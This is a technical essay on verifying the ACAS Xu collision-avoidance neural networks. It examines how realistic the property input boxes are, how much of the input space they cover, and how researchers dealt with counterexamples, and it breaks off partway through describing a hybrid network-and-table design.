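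Where the conversion from feet takes place can affect the solver's results. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a compiler that solves the scaling equations for the physical variables and substitutes the result, so the solver receives bounds on the network's inputs. It turned all ten ACAS Xu properties, written in physical units, into 42 queries in about half a second. Alberti and colleagues instead used their platform, CAISAR, to add the scaling to the network as extra operations. The solver PyRAT had settled six of the ten properties in rescaled form, but with these operations added it settled only two of those six and ran out of time on the others. The Python version of another solver, Marabou, reported counterexamples to φ4, φ5 and φ9 that should not exist.

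### Why a box fits

In the random encounter above, any one of the five values can change to any other value in its range, and the result is still an encounter. The bearing of an aircraft does not determine its heading, and neither determines its speed. In symbols, the set V of valid inputs is close to a product of intervals,

V ≈ I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅,

and a product of intervals is a box. There are exceptions, such as speeds that a particular aircraft cannot fly, but they don't stop the box from being a sensible first description.

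The choice of coordinates helps because the region within ten nautical miles of the ownship is exactly a box in distance and bearing. The same region is a disc in Cartesian coordinates, and the smallest square around it has 27% more area, with corners 14 nautical miles from the ownship, outside the networks' range.

Readable coordinates alone do not guarantee a good fit. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* considers the moment when an intruder first comes within sensor range, which it sets at 8,000 feet. The intruder has to be flying into the circle, so its heading must lie within 90 degrees of the direction towards the ownship:

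θ + π/2 ≤ ψ ≤ θ + 3π/2, up to full turns.

An intruder that appears dead ahead can have any heading between 90 and 270 degrees, while one that appears directly to the left needs a heading between 180 and 360. Every heading is valid at some bearing, so a single box that covers all bearings has to include all headings, and half of that box is intruders flying out of the circle. Both angles are still easy to interpret, but the valid headings depend on the bearing, so the valid set is a slanted band.

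### Where the bounds come from

The outer limits of the input range come from the grid of the score table. The networks were trained on every combination of the grid's values, so the training data fill a box regardless of how real traffic is distributed.

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only the inputs the network will receive in operation, a set they call the data manifold. For most networks, nobody has a precise definition of this set, so people approximate it with a small region around each training example. For ACAS Xu, the regions around the grid points together make up the whole input box, so the box is the set to cover.

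But the box then marks the limits of the table, which may differ from those of air traffic. The upper speed limit of 1,200 feet per second is faster than sound. A survey of air traffic would also show how often each kind of encounter occurs and which speeds go with which distances, and the box includes neither. A property must hold at every point in the box, so a single violation refutes it, even in a corner that no aircraft ever reaches.

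The origin of the narrower bounds in the individual properties is less certain. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software formulated the properties, though Cordeiro and colleagues count nine and Katz and colleagues list ten. Those engineers knew what a dangerous encounter looks like. But the distance bound in φ1 is a round number only on the network's input scale, so it was probably chosen on that scale, and no physical argument favors it over 55,000 or 57,000 feet.

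### Knowing the right output

A box is of little use to a solver without a required output. For ACAS Xu, there are two ways to find one.

One way to tell that an advisory is wrong is to reason about the encounter. In the φ3 box, the aircraft are less than a second from meeting, so COC is wrong when vertical separation is lost or about to be lost. This argument applies to every point in the box. The other way is to compare the advisory with the score table. When Reluplex found a counterexample to φ8, Katz and colleagues treated it as a fault because the network disagreed with the table there, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy.

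However, the table has entries only at its grid points. Its 120 million points come to about 2.7 million for each of the 45 networks, or roughly 19 values per coordinate if all five had equally many. Evenly spaced distances would then be more than 3,000 feet apart. The φ3 box spans 300 feet of distance, so it may contain no grid point. In that case, only the geometry supports the requirement.

The table can also be wrong. Julian and colleagues found in simulation that the networks did better than the table on most of the measures they used, and they attribute this to the networks smoothing out artefacts of the table's grid. So where the two disagree, the network may be right. A property taken from the table tests whether the network copies the table faithfully, not whether its advisory is safe.

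Even so, most neural networks have no such reference. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* notes that a network's expected behaviour is usually given as a set of examples, which specify it only at individual points. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) goes further, claiming that writing a proper specification on the input space by hand is no easier than programming a solution directly. ACAS Xu fits that claim well because a programmed solution already existed. Dynamic programming had produced the advisories, and the network only had to compress them. People normally turn to machine learning when they have examples but no algorithm, and in that case they have no source for Q. Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception.

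### Counting cells

Dividing each of the five coordinates into ten intervals gives 10⁵ = 100,000 cells. Each cell spans one nautical mile of distance, 36 degrees of each angle, 110 feet per second of the ownship's speed, and 120 of the intruder's. A solver can work through all of them, but many would contain encounters that call for different advisories.

A finer grid takes longer to check. Covering the range with boxes the size of the one in φ3 takes about 40 million boxes for each network. At a tenth of a second per box, one machine would need 46 days, although many machines could share the work. With 30 coordinates, even the coarse grid would have 10³⁰ cells, too many for any practical number of machines to check.

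When a solver splits the input domain, the number of pieces also grows exponentially with dimension. Halving every coordinate once gives 32 pieces in five dimensions and more than a billion in 30. In tests by Alberti and colleagues, the solver nnenum found a counterexample to φ7, where the box is the full input range of N₁,₉, in about two minutes.

With so few coordinates, a program can even check a property without a solver. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) adds a layer that rounds each input to a grid value before it reaches a trained ACAS Xu network. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, and the program runs it on every one within the property's bounds. For a grid as fine as the original table, this takes up to 2.7 million evaluations of about 13,000 multiplications each, or some 35 billion multiplications in total, which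 a modern computer can do in seconds. The guarantee applies to the network together with its rounding layer, and the scores of this combined system jump at the edges of the cells, as the table's do.

### Few coordinates are not the same as readable ones

An input region described by only five numbers can still be hard to interpret. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives a guarantee that one of the ACAS Xu networks advises COC for every input within a distance of 0.28 from the vector (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33). Few engineers could tell from these numbers whether the guarantee is reassuring.

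Judging the advisory and the radius requires converting the vector to physical units. If the vector follows the order and scaling of the public networks, the intruder is 31,200 feet away, to the left and slightly behind, and flies off to the left at 996 feet per second while the ownship flies at 1,013. The gap grows by about 1,350 feet every second, so COC is clearly right. The radius of 0.28 is more doubtful. Along a single coordinate, it amounts to 16,900 feet of distance, 101 degrees of angle, or over 300 feet per second of speed. Ownship speeds would then reach 1,321 feet per second, well above anything in the training data.

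That conversion exists because people defined the five variables before training any network. The individual coordinates of a learned code have no predefined quantities to convert back to. Suppose an encoder compressed camera images into five numbers z₁ to z₅. Their space would have the same 100,000 cells, and a solver might handle it just as easily, but nobody could say whether 0.3 ≤ z₂ ≤ 0.4 is a sensible bound. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) introduced a benchmark with boxes of this kind, in a 30-dimensional space of sentence embeddings whose coordinates have no names.

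The settings of a driving simulator, by contrast, have clear meanings but too many combinations to check. Seshia and colleagues describe a semantic feature space, in which each point s lists the contents of a scene, such as the other cars, the pedestrians and the shape of the road. A rendering procedure R then produces the raw input x = R(s). An engineer could read and dispute a bound on any of these settings, but 200 settings with only two values each already give about 10⁶⁰ scenes. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, searches such a space for scenes in which the whole system fails. The search cannot cover the space, so finding no failures proves nothing about the scenes it did not test.

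The number of coordinates also matters less when nobody tries to cover the whole range. Daggitt and colleagues note in the *Vehicle* paper that specialised solvers can verify properties of networks with up to millions of neurons, and a solver can often prove something about a small box even when the input has hundreds of coordinates. In that setting it is harder to decide which box is worth verifying and what the output should be, and a faster solver helps with neither.

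Networks outside aviation can meet the same conditions. *Vancomycert* (2026) verifies a drug-delivery system whose network has five named inputs. It defines a clinically viable patient as a hyperrectangle, and the specification includes the scaling, so the bounds are still expressed in realistic patient values. Independence is probably the condition it meets least well, since many bodily measurements, such as height and weight, rise and fall together. A box wide enough to include every real patient would then also include combinations of values that no patient could have.

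## Could every encounter in the boxes happen?

Like a box of patients that includes people who could not exist, the ACAS Xu boxes may include encounters that could not happen. An input can meet three standards, each stricter than the one before:

- It is **readable** if someone can translate the five numbers into a description of two aircraft.
- It is **physically possible** if two real aircraft could be in those positions at those speeds.
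- It is **reachable in operation** if an encounter can arrive at it while the ownship follows the system's own advisories.

Almost every point in the ten boxes can be read as an encounter. Arithmetic on the published bounds is mostly enough to tell whether that encounter is physically possible. Whether the aircraft could reach that point depends on what the system advised earlier, so testing this requires following whole encounters, which a later section covers.

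φ5 shows how the last two standards differ. Two aircraft can certainly be 400 feet apart at the same altitude. But φ5 concerns N₁,₁, the network for a previous advisory of clear of conflict (COC), and on straight courses the aircraft were at most about 1,200 feet apart one second earlier. An encounter gets there only if the system gave no warning at that distance, or if the aircraft lost their vertical separation unexpectedly.

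### Predicting the closest approach

For two aircraft that fly straight, Julian and colleagues give formulas for when they will be closest and how far apart they will then be. Place the ownship at the origin, flying along the x-axis. Each second, the intruder's position relative to the ownship changes by

dₓ = v_int cos ψ − v_own and d_y = v_int sin ψ,

and the aircraft are closest after

t = −ρ (dₓ cos θ + d_y sin θ) / (dₓ² + d_y²)

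seconds. A negative t means that they are already moving apart. At time t, the intruder is at (ρ cos θ + t dₓ, ρ sin θ + t d_y), and the length of this vector is the separation.

These formulas can expose mistakes in handwritten encounters. *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, defines ten test encounters in which the aircraft collide if neither turns. The MathWorks software example *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* changes the values in two of them so that every collision happens after exactly 100 seconds. In one of the two, "Left Closing", the aircraft start 43,736 feet apart in the original paper and would take more than seven minutes to collide at the stated speeds and headings. MathWorks reduces the distance to 10,000 feet.

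### Which aircraft fly at these speeds?

φ1 and φ2 require an ownship speed of at least 1,145 feet per second, or 678 knots. In a standard atmosphere, sound travels at about 1,116 feet per second at sea level and 968 above 36,000 feet, so the ownship is supersonic at any altitude. The intruder flies at 60 feet per second (36 knots) or less, which suits a balloon or a slow helicopter. The encounter is physically possible, since supersonic target drones exist, but few unmanned aircraft could take part in it.

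Engineers flight-tested ACAS Xu in 2014 on Ikhana, a research aircraft that NASA retired in 2018. NASA's fact sheet *Ikhana* (2021) describes it as a Predator B with a turboprop engine and a wingspan of 66 feet. NASA's web page *Ikhana* lists its airspeed as 171 knots (289 feet per second), a quarter of what φ1 requires. The leaflet *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA)*, from the manufacturer GA-ASI, gives a maximum speed of 242 miles per hour (210 knots, or 355 feet per second) for the related MQ-9B.

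Ikhana's listed speed is within the ownship speed bounds of only φ5, φ6 and φ7. The boxes for φ1 to φ4, φ8 and φ10 include only ownship speeds of 600 feet per second or more, and the box for φ9 includes none above 150. So a proof of φ3 or φ4 doesn't cover any encounter in which the ownship flies at Ikhana's listed speed.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues take a more generous view, describing speeds from a slow take-off to just over Mach 1 as the full range of reasonable velocities. They set this range at 100 to 1,145 feet per second for the ownship and 60 to 1,145 for the intruder. Even so, φ1 overlaps with it only where the ownship flies at exactly 1,145 and the intruder at exactly 60. The researchers probably took these two limits from φ1, since the numbers match.

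A later table for small drones has a much lower limit on ownship speed. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues worked with an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the variant for small unmanned aircraft. Its ownship speeds run from 100 to 472 feet per second (280 knots), while the intruder's still run from 0 to 1,200, which makes sense because a slow drone can meet a fast jet. With these ownship speeds, six of the ten published boxes would be empty.

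High speed also makes the advisories harder to follow. In a level turn, the bank angle satisfies

tan(bank) = vω / g,

where v is the speed, ω the turn rate in radians per second and g the acceleration due to gravity. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second needs a bank of about 25 degrees at Ikhana's speed. At the speeds in φ4 it needs 58 to 63 degrees, and the wings must carry about twice the aircraft's weight. A fighter can do that, but many other aircraft cannot.

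Most of the φ1 box contains no threat. For any given headings and speeds, the two aircraft will pass within 500 feet only if the intruder's bearing lies within a window about one degree wide, or roughly 0.3% of all bearings. Even inside that window, they are 44 to 56 seconds from meeting. So it is reasonable to require a favorable COC score almost everywhere in the box, however unusual the two aircraft are.

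### Is there still time to turn?

The aircraft in the φ3 box pass each other in under a second, before the next advisory is due. A turn that lasts t seconds moves the ownship sideways by about

½ v ω t².

At 980 feet per second, a strong turn lasting 0.93 seconds shifts an aircraft by 22 feet, the most that any encounter in the box allows. The two aircraft may miss each other by about 150 feet without the turn, but even with the extra 22 feet they would be far less than 500 feet apart. So if they have already lost vertical separation (τ = 0), no advisory can prevent a near mid-air collision.

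φ4 leaves more time because the intruder is flying the same way. The aircraft close at 200 to 500 feet per second, so they meet after 3 to 9 seconds. The next table gives the closest approach for an intruder directly ahead if the ownship starts to turn at once and keeps turning at the same rate. Speeds are in feet per second.

| Encounter | Time to meet if neither turns | Closest approach, weak turn | Closest approach, strong turn |
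|---|---|---|---|
| φ3, slowest: 1,800 ft, ownship 980, intruder 960 | 0.9 s | 11 ft | 22 ft |
| φ3, fastest: 1,500 ft, ownship 1,200, intruder 1,200 | 0.6 s | 6 ft | 12 ft |
| φ4, slowest closure: 1,800 ft, ownship 1,000, intruder 800 | 9 s | 770 ft | 1,070 ft |
| φ4, middle of the box: 1,650 ft, ownship 1,100, intruder 750 | 4.7 s | 300 ft | 540 ft |
| φ4, fastest closure: 1,500 ft, ownship 1,200, intruder 700 | 3 s | 140 ft | 270 ft |

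In φ4, the choice of advisory can decide whether a near mid-air collision happens. At the slowest closure, a weak turn is enough to prevent one. In the middle of the box, only a strong turn works, and it clears the limit by about 40 feet. A weak turn there would satisfy φ4 but leave the aircraft too close. At the fastest closure, neither turn works. Any delay by the pilot or the aircraft would reduce the separation.

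For φ3, a strong turn would have to start much earlier. At the lowest speeds in its box, the ownship needs about 4.4 seconds to move 500 feet sideways. In that time the aircraft close by roughly 8,600 feet, but the box only includes separations up to 1,800 feet.

Whether an encounter is dangerous also depends on τ, the time until vertical separation is lost. If τ is 5 seconds, the φ3 aircraft pass each other while one is still safely above the other. By the time they lose vertical separation, they are at least 7,900 feet apart and flying away from each other, even if neither has turned. The geometry rules out COC throughout the φ3 box when τ is 0 and in part of it when τ is 1. Those two values account for 10 of the 42 networks in the property. For the other 32, a ban on COC needs another reason, such as uncertainty about τ, since an intruder may change its rate of climb or descent. In φ4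 the aircraft stay close for longer, so the geometric argument still applies to part of the box when τ is 10.

φ5 begins after a near mid-air collision has occurred. Its distances run from 250 to 400 feet, and N₁,₁ is a network for τ = 0, so every input in the box already meets the definition. The advisory can still affect whether the aircraft touch. If neither turns, they pass left side to left side, with 50 to 156 feet between their centers. Two aircraft with Ikhana's wingspan would strike each other at any separation below 66 feet. The required strong right turn is therefore in the sensible direction, but it moves the ownship at most 40 feet before they pass. If both fly at Ikhana's speed, it moves the ownship no more than 4 feet.

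These distances are also below the 499 feet at which the training data probably began. The table that Irfan and colleagues used lists 499 feet as its shortest distance, just inside the 500-foot limit, presumably because the designers saw no need to distinguish between closer positions. For anything closer, the score table uses the nearest grid point, but a network has to extrapolate, and φ5 tests that extrapolation.

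### Where the coordinates break down

At a distance of 0, the two aircraft are at the same horizontal position, possibly one above the other, so bearing has no meaning and every θ from −π to π describes the same state. The boxes for φ7 and φ8 both include this distance, where a network can give different advisories for the same encounter if the inputs differ in θ. Very short distances cause nearly the same problem. An intruder that drops back from 10 feet ahead to 10 feet behind has moved only 20 feet, but its bearing has changed by 180 degrees.

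Angles also cause problems at larger distances, because −π and π are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the input range. The grid that Irfan and colleagues describe has 41 values from −π to π for each angle, so it presumably stores this direction twice. A table can hold the same scores in both places, but a ReLU network can give different outputs at the two ends. Bak and Tran suspect that such a difference caused one simulated collision.

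The jump also splits head-on encounters in two, and five properties cover only one side. φ3 covers only headings just below π. The headings in φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10 start next to −π and extend only 0.005 or 0.01 radians (0.3 or 0.6 degrees) upwards. Adding boxes for the other side would close the gap, just as φ6 already uses two boxes to cover bearings to the left and right.

Symmetry does not cover the missing headings. Swapping left and right negates θ and ψ and exchanges left and right advisories. Julian and colleagues mention earlier work that used this symmetry in the score table to compress it. If the networks had exactly the same symmetry, a proof of φ3 on the network for a previous weak left turn would also cover the missing headings on the one for a previous weak right turn. But the developers trained each network separately, so nothing guarantees that their outputs mirror each other.

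Encoding each angle as its sine and cosine could remove these faults, since −π and π would then have the same values. But the two numbers must satisfy sin² + cos² = 1, so a box over them would contain many pairs that correspond to no angle.

Irfan and colleagues replaced distance and bearing with Cartesian coordinates, x = ρ cos θ and y = ρ sin θ, because predicting the aircraft's positions over time in polar coordinates would have required functions that cause large approximation errors. The change also removes the problem at ρ = 0 and the jump in θ, but not the jump in ψ.

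The drawback is that a range of distances and bearings becomes a slice of a ring, with two straight sides and two curved ones, instead of a box. Irfan and colleagues keep the straight sides, replace the outer arc with the line between its ends, and replace the inner arc with a tangent at its midpoint. This region lies inside the original, so any counterexample in it is genuine, but a proof doesn't cover the strips along the arcs. For φ3, the strips would be at most about 3 feet wide. For each of the two wide slices in φ6, the outer strip would be more than 40,000 feet wide at its widest point, so the slice would first have to be cut into narrower ones.

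### How much of the range do the boxes cover?

A box's share of the input volume is the product of five fractions, one per input. For φ3 this is

(300 / 60,760) × (0.12 / 2π) × (0.0416 / 2π) × (220 / 1,100) × (240 / 1,200) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

The shares below refer to the inputs of a single network. For φ6, the calculation stops at the range limit of 60,760 feet.

| Property | Share of the input volume | About one part in |
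|---|---|---|
| φ7 | 100% | 1 |
| φ8 | 0.11% | 920 |
| φ6, both boxes | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| φ1 and φ2 | 0.02% | 5,000 |
| φ10 | 0.0034% | 29,000 |
| φ9 | 0.0000031% | 32 million |
| φ3 | 0.0000025% | 40 million |
| φ5 | 0.00000057% | 180 million |
| φ4 | 0 | – |

φ4 has no volume because it fixes ψ at exactly 0. It would be a mistake to conclude that its encounters never happen. Aircraft on the same route often fly almost parallel courses, and a measured heading has only so many digits, so a reading of exactly 0 can occur.

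A box's share of the volume would equal its probability only if every combination of the five inputs were equally likely. The shares also depend on the choice of coordinates. The calculation above gives each foot of distance the same weight, although a ring far from the ownship covers more ground than an equally wide ring close to it. Measuring the intruder's position by ground area instead leaves the encounters in each box unchanged, but the share of φ1 nearly doubles and that of φ3 falls by a factor of 18.

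Air traffic is also far from uniform. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues made only one of their ten test encounters head-on, because air traffic control and federal regulations generally keep opposing traffic at least 1,000 feet apart in altitude. They cite a US rule that assigns eastbound flights (headings from 0 to 179 degrees) to odd thousands of feet plus 500, and westbound flights to even thousands plus 500. Under that rule, two aircraft in the φ3 box can share a cruising altitude only if one flies within about 2.4 degrees of due north and the other within 2.4 degrees of due south. Other head-on encounters happen only if an aircraft is climbing, descending or at the wrong altitude. The rule therefore makes φ3 encounters rare, but they still matter because preventing collisions in such cases is one reason to carry an avoidance system.

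Bak and Tran similarly contrast their simulations with an earlier evaluation of the networks, which drew 1.5 million encounters from probability distributions of actual manoeuvres. To match the assumptions of their safety proof, they instead sampled speeds and angles evenly over the whole operating range, so a supersonic ownship was as likely as one flying at Ikhana's speed.

The same caution applies to results given as percentages of volume. Irfan and colleagues grouped neighboring grid points with the same advisory into boxes and measured the share of each box's volume where the networks gave that advisory. In a sample of about 1% of the boxes, the median network was correct in this sense over 99.66% of the volume, and the worst over 67.03%. If the failures lay where aircraft often meet, they could affect a much larger share of real encounters than these figures suggest.

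### Extreme cases on purpose

A defender of the boxes can reply that a sanity check does not need a typical encounter. Katz and colleagues wanted to show that the networks give no unnecessary turning advisories, that regions with the same advisory contain no inconsistent ones, and that strong alerts do not appear when τ is high. Extreme cases suit such checks because experts can more easily agree on the right answer. They might disagree about whether an intruder five miles away calls for a weak turn, but fewer would accept COC when two aircraft at the same altitude are less than a second from passing almost through each other, even if a turn could no longer help. A network that fails there has learned something wrong, and the same fault may affect ordinary encounters.

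Because its sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu also evaluates states that no aircraft is in. According to Julian and colleagues, the system uses an unscented Kalman filter, which represents an uncertain measurement by several weighted samples around the best estimate. It adds up each advisory's weighted scores over the samples and picks the advisory with the best total. If the intruder is 600 feet away, one sample may put it at 450 feet or give it a speed that it cannot fly. The scores at those inputs still influence the advisory, which is a good reason to make a box somewhat larger than the set of encounters that could happen.

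Neither argument justifies applying a proof outside its box. Even if φ3 holds at 1,800 feet, the network might still advise COC at 8,600 feet, where a strong turn can only just prevent a near mid-air collision at the lowest speeds in the box. None of the ten published properties requires a turn for a fast, head-on intruder at that distance.

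## What was done with inputs that violated a property?

The literature on the ACAS Xu networks contains no known case of anyone dismissing a counterexample as an unrealistic encounter, although some of the boxes contain encounters that few aircraft could ever have. The box for φ2, for example, holds only supersonic ownships and intruders slower than 36 knots, but Katz and colleagues defended the networks' behaviour instead of dismissing the inputs. The closest case is in the DeepSafe work, where experts set some inputs aside as border cases because they lay close to a change of advisory, not because the aircraft were unrealistic.

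Researchers accepted violations, repaired the networks, loosened the requirement, or kept part of the score table as a backup. One team has since compressed the table enough to make a network unnecessary.

### Accepting the φ2 violations

φ2 requires that clear of conflict (COC) never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. After Reluplex refuted it on 35 networks, Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks, they explain, have a strong bias towards the advisory they gave last, so after a turn they may keep turning even when the intruder is far away.

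Such a bias is useful because a pilot could hardly follow an alert that switched on and off every second. The score table contains something similar. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, found that in part of the input space the table adds 4,000 to the cost of COC if the previous advisory was a turn. For comparison, the steepest jump they describe, at distances under 5,000 feet, is from 0 to 15,000.

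This explanation is incomplete, because a preference for repeating an advisory explains why that advisory scores best, but φ2 is about which one scores worst. When the previous advisory was weak left, COC can be the worst of the five only if reversing into a strong right turn scores better than ending the turn. A penalty on COC itself, rather than a preference for weak left, would account for that.

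The bias toward repeating the previous advisory also does not explain the violations of φ2 in the networks that the 2017 tests left out. The previous advisory for these nine networks is COC, so the bias should favor COC, yet five of them violate φ2.

A single counterexample also doesn't show how much of the box is affected. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that COC has the worst score in at least 2.35% of the φ2 box for N₂,₇, the network for a previous weak left turn and a τ of 60 seconds. Only about 0.3% of the box puts the aircraft on a collision course, and even those aircraft pass each other before they lose vertical separation. So the threat of a collision can't be the reason for the bad score either.

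φ2 is a poor requirement for a system that is supposed to hold its turns. φ8 handles the same situation better, because it accepts either COC or the previous advisory. But Katz and colleagues did not rewrite φ2 along those lines, and they don't report comparing its counterexamples with the score table, as they did for φ8. They may well be right that the requirement was at fault. Without that comparison, their verdict still excuses the networks more than it clears them.

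Later evidence from the lookup tables is suggestive but indirect. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties on the five operational tables, one for each previous advisory, and reported that φ2 fails on the tables for COC, strong left and strong right. However, their method keeps only the advisory for each state, not the scores, so it cannot test which score is worst. Their verdicts on φ1 and φ2 are identical for all five tables, which suggests that they replaced both properties with one requirement on the advisory, probably that it must be COC. If so, the tables themselves contain some turn advisories for a slow intruder nine miles away.

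### Repairing the networks

φ8 is a clearer case. It requires N₂,₉ to advise COC or continue a weak left turn, and the counterexample disagreed with the table. The check by Boniol and colleagues supports the view that the network was wrong, since φ8 holds on the operational table for a previous weak left turn. φ7 likewise holds on the table for a previous COC, while N₁,₉ violates it. In fact, φ5 to φ10 all hold on the tables for the previous advisories that they were written for. The failures that Boniol and colleagues report for φ5 and φ7 are on other tables, to which the published properties never applied. One caveat is that the networks learned from an early prototype of the table, which may differ from the operational version.

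Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address the φ8 fault, but the public networks have not changed, and solvers still find the violation in the yearly competition. Other researchers have repaired copies of the networks. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) counts 36 repair tasks: 34 networks that violate φ2, one that violates φ7 and one that violates φ8.

In one family of methods, a solver finds a counterexample, a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network handles it correctly, and the solver searches again. The loop ends when no counterexample is left. *SpecRepair* (2021) applies this counterexample-guided repair to the ACAS Xu networks and their ten properties, and *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the 34 φ2 violations as test cases.

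Retraining also has to preserve what the network already does well, which normally requires the training data. The ACAS Xu training data are not available, so the 2023 work sampled inputs at random and treated the original network's scores as correct. A network repaired this way is trained to match the original everywhere except at the violations, so it keeps any other disagreements with the table. For φ2, the repair also removes behaviour that Katz and colleagues had accepted. Satisfying the property does not by itself make the repaired network's advisories better.

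*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) computes the repair directly and tests it on φ8. The method could not use the property as published, for two reasons. First, it has to divide the domain into pieces on which the network is linear, and for networks of this size the available techniques could do this only in two dimensions, while the φ8 box has five. Second, the property allows "COC or weak left", and the method relies on a linear program, which optimises a quantity under a list of linear conditions and cannot express a choice between two of them.

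The researchers got around the first obstacle by picking ten random two-dimensional slices of the box that contained violations. For the second, they used a stricter property without the "or", so any network that satisfies it also satisfies φ8. If the output satisfies this property at the corners of a linear piece, it does so everywhere on that piece. They therefore used a linear program to look for the smallest change to the weights that makes the output correct at the corners.

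The method repaired all ten slices, with a proof that covers every point on them. The repaired network also gave the right answer at all 5,466 points that the researchers used to check whether the repair had caused errors elsewhere. But the slices are planes, which have no volume in the five-dimensional box, so the proof does not cover the space between them.

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports a repair success rate of 100% on ACAS Xu safety violations for four methods: the new method PatchPro, the 2021 method just described, REASSURE and ART. Removing known violations is therefore close to a solved problem on this benchmark.

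The networks also differ from the operational tables in ways the ten properties don't cover. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the public networks, one for each previous advisory, with those tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the table advises COC, but in only 57% to 70% of states where it orders a turn. Some of this gap may come from changes to the tables since the prototype, but it is far larger than the few counterexamples to the ten properties would suggest. A repair aimed at those properties would leave most of it in place.

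### Loosening the requirement

Sometimes meeting a requirement takes more precision than any network can deliver. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, which studies VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system that avoids collisions by climbing or descending. Its inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the climb rates of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time τ until horizontal separation is lost. It has nine advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and one network for each previous advisory. A near mid-air collision here means that the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

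The researchers derived their domains from equations of motion instead of choosing bounds by hand. An advisory is safe in a given state if the ownship can follow it for the whole encounter without a near mid-air collision. This standard is too strict for single advisories, because the system issues a new one every second and can correct itself. The researchers therefore call an advisory **safeable** if the ownship can follow it for one second and the system can still prevent the collision afterwards by reversing or strengthening the manoeuvre.

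As an invented example, suppose both aircraft are flying level, the intruder is 200 feet above the ownship, and they will lose horizontal separation in ten seconds. The system advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the ownship accelerates upwards at a quarter of g. After ten seconds it has climbed about 210 feet and collides with the intruder. If the system reverses the advisory after one second to a descent at the same rate, and the ownship accelerates downwards at a third of g, it ends up about 170 feet below its starting altitude and 370 feet below the intruder. The climb advisory was therefore unsafe but safeable, because a later advisory could still prevent the collision.

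The network must give a safeable advisory whenever one exists. If an encounter starts in a safeable state and the network always meets this requirement, no collision occurs. The search excludes states in which every advisory fails, because no network output could help there.

Reluplex can only handle linear bounds, but the edges of these regions are curved. The team therefore split the ownship's climb rate into 100 ranges of 2 feet per second, replaced the curves with straight segments, and cut the regions into slices along τ. Each slice lies between two values of τ and between two sloping lines in altitude, so it is not a box, although its variables are just as easy to interpret.

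This produced 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours on nine parallel threads. Reluplex found a counterexample in 3,957 of them, or 9.4% (the paper gives 9.14%, probably a typo). About two thirds of the counterexamples concern COC. After a COC advisory, counterexamples were most common about seven seconds before the loss of horizontal separation.

Approximating the curves with line segments could have produced false counterexamples, so Julian and colleagues ran another 143,048 queries to check. They drew the segments once slightly outside the true region and once slightly inside it, at five levels of detail. Every version gave 1,476 counterexamples, so the approximation had not caused them.

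Many violations lay where two advisories meet. The ownship must descend if the intruder is slightly above it and climb if the intruder is slightly below. The region where climbing fails and the region where descending fails touch at a single point, and no third advisory works near that point. To satisfy the requirement, the network has to switch advisories exactly there, but a trained network only approximates the switch. If it switches a foot too high or too low, it gives the wrong advisory in a narrow strip, which a complete solver will find.

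The proposed remedy, **safeable2**, restricts the requirement to states in which at least two advisories are safeable, so the network has some room to switch between advisories. Julian and colleagues hoped this would remove "spurious" counterexamples, by which they meant violations of an overly strict requirement, not encounters that could never happen. But it leaves a gap in the safety argument, because in a state with only one safeable advisory, the network could now choose a wrong one without violating the requirement. A full proof would also have to show that encounters never reach such states.

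Some violations were not harmless. In one example, the network advised COC when a collision was imminent and another advisory could still have prevented it. The researchers treat this as a real fault and suggest using such cases to improve both the policy and the network. They don't say how many of the 3,957 counterexamples were of each kind.

In their small-drone study, Irfan and colleagues did not test the boundaries where the table switches advisories, because these lay between their boxes. They still found counterexamples in every network. When a box failed, their program split it into four parts and tested each again, down to pieces 5% as wide as the full range of each variable. It counted any piece that still failed as entirely faulty, so the reported faulty volume is slightly too high. On average, the networks gave the table's advisory in 97.68% of the tested volume, and 41 of the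 45 were above 95%. One failed box covered a large region where the table advises COC after a strong left turn, with 40 seconds until the loss of vertical separation. The network gave other advisories in a few small pockets of that region.

The team repaired none of these faults. Instead, it examined whole encounters to see whether the faults could lead to a collision.

Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used the solver Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network that was trained by reinforcement learning and has no underlying table. Cofer (2023) summarises the results in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. When both aircraft fly in the same direction and are less than 2,750 metres apart, the ownship always turns away, as it should. But when an oncoming intruder is at the minimum distance, the ownship does not turn away. Cofer lists this as unintended behaviour, although the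 input is at the edge of the domain and might have been dismissed for that reason.

### Keeping part of the table

A different response is to let the network fail in known places and use the table there. Damour and colleagues proposed such a hybrid design for ACAS Xu. It works as follows:

1. Take the lookup table as the specification and train the networks on all of it. Developers normally try to prevent a network from memorising its training data, but here memorising is the goal.
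2. Divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighboring grid points of the table.
3. For each box, list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
4. Use a solver to check which advisories the network can give anywhere in the box. The box passes if all of them are on the list.
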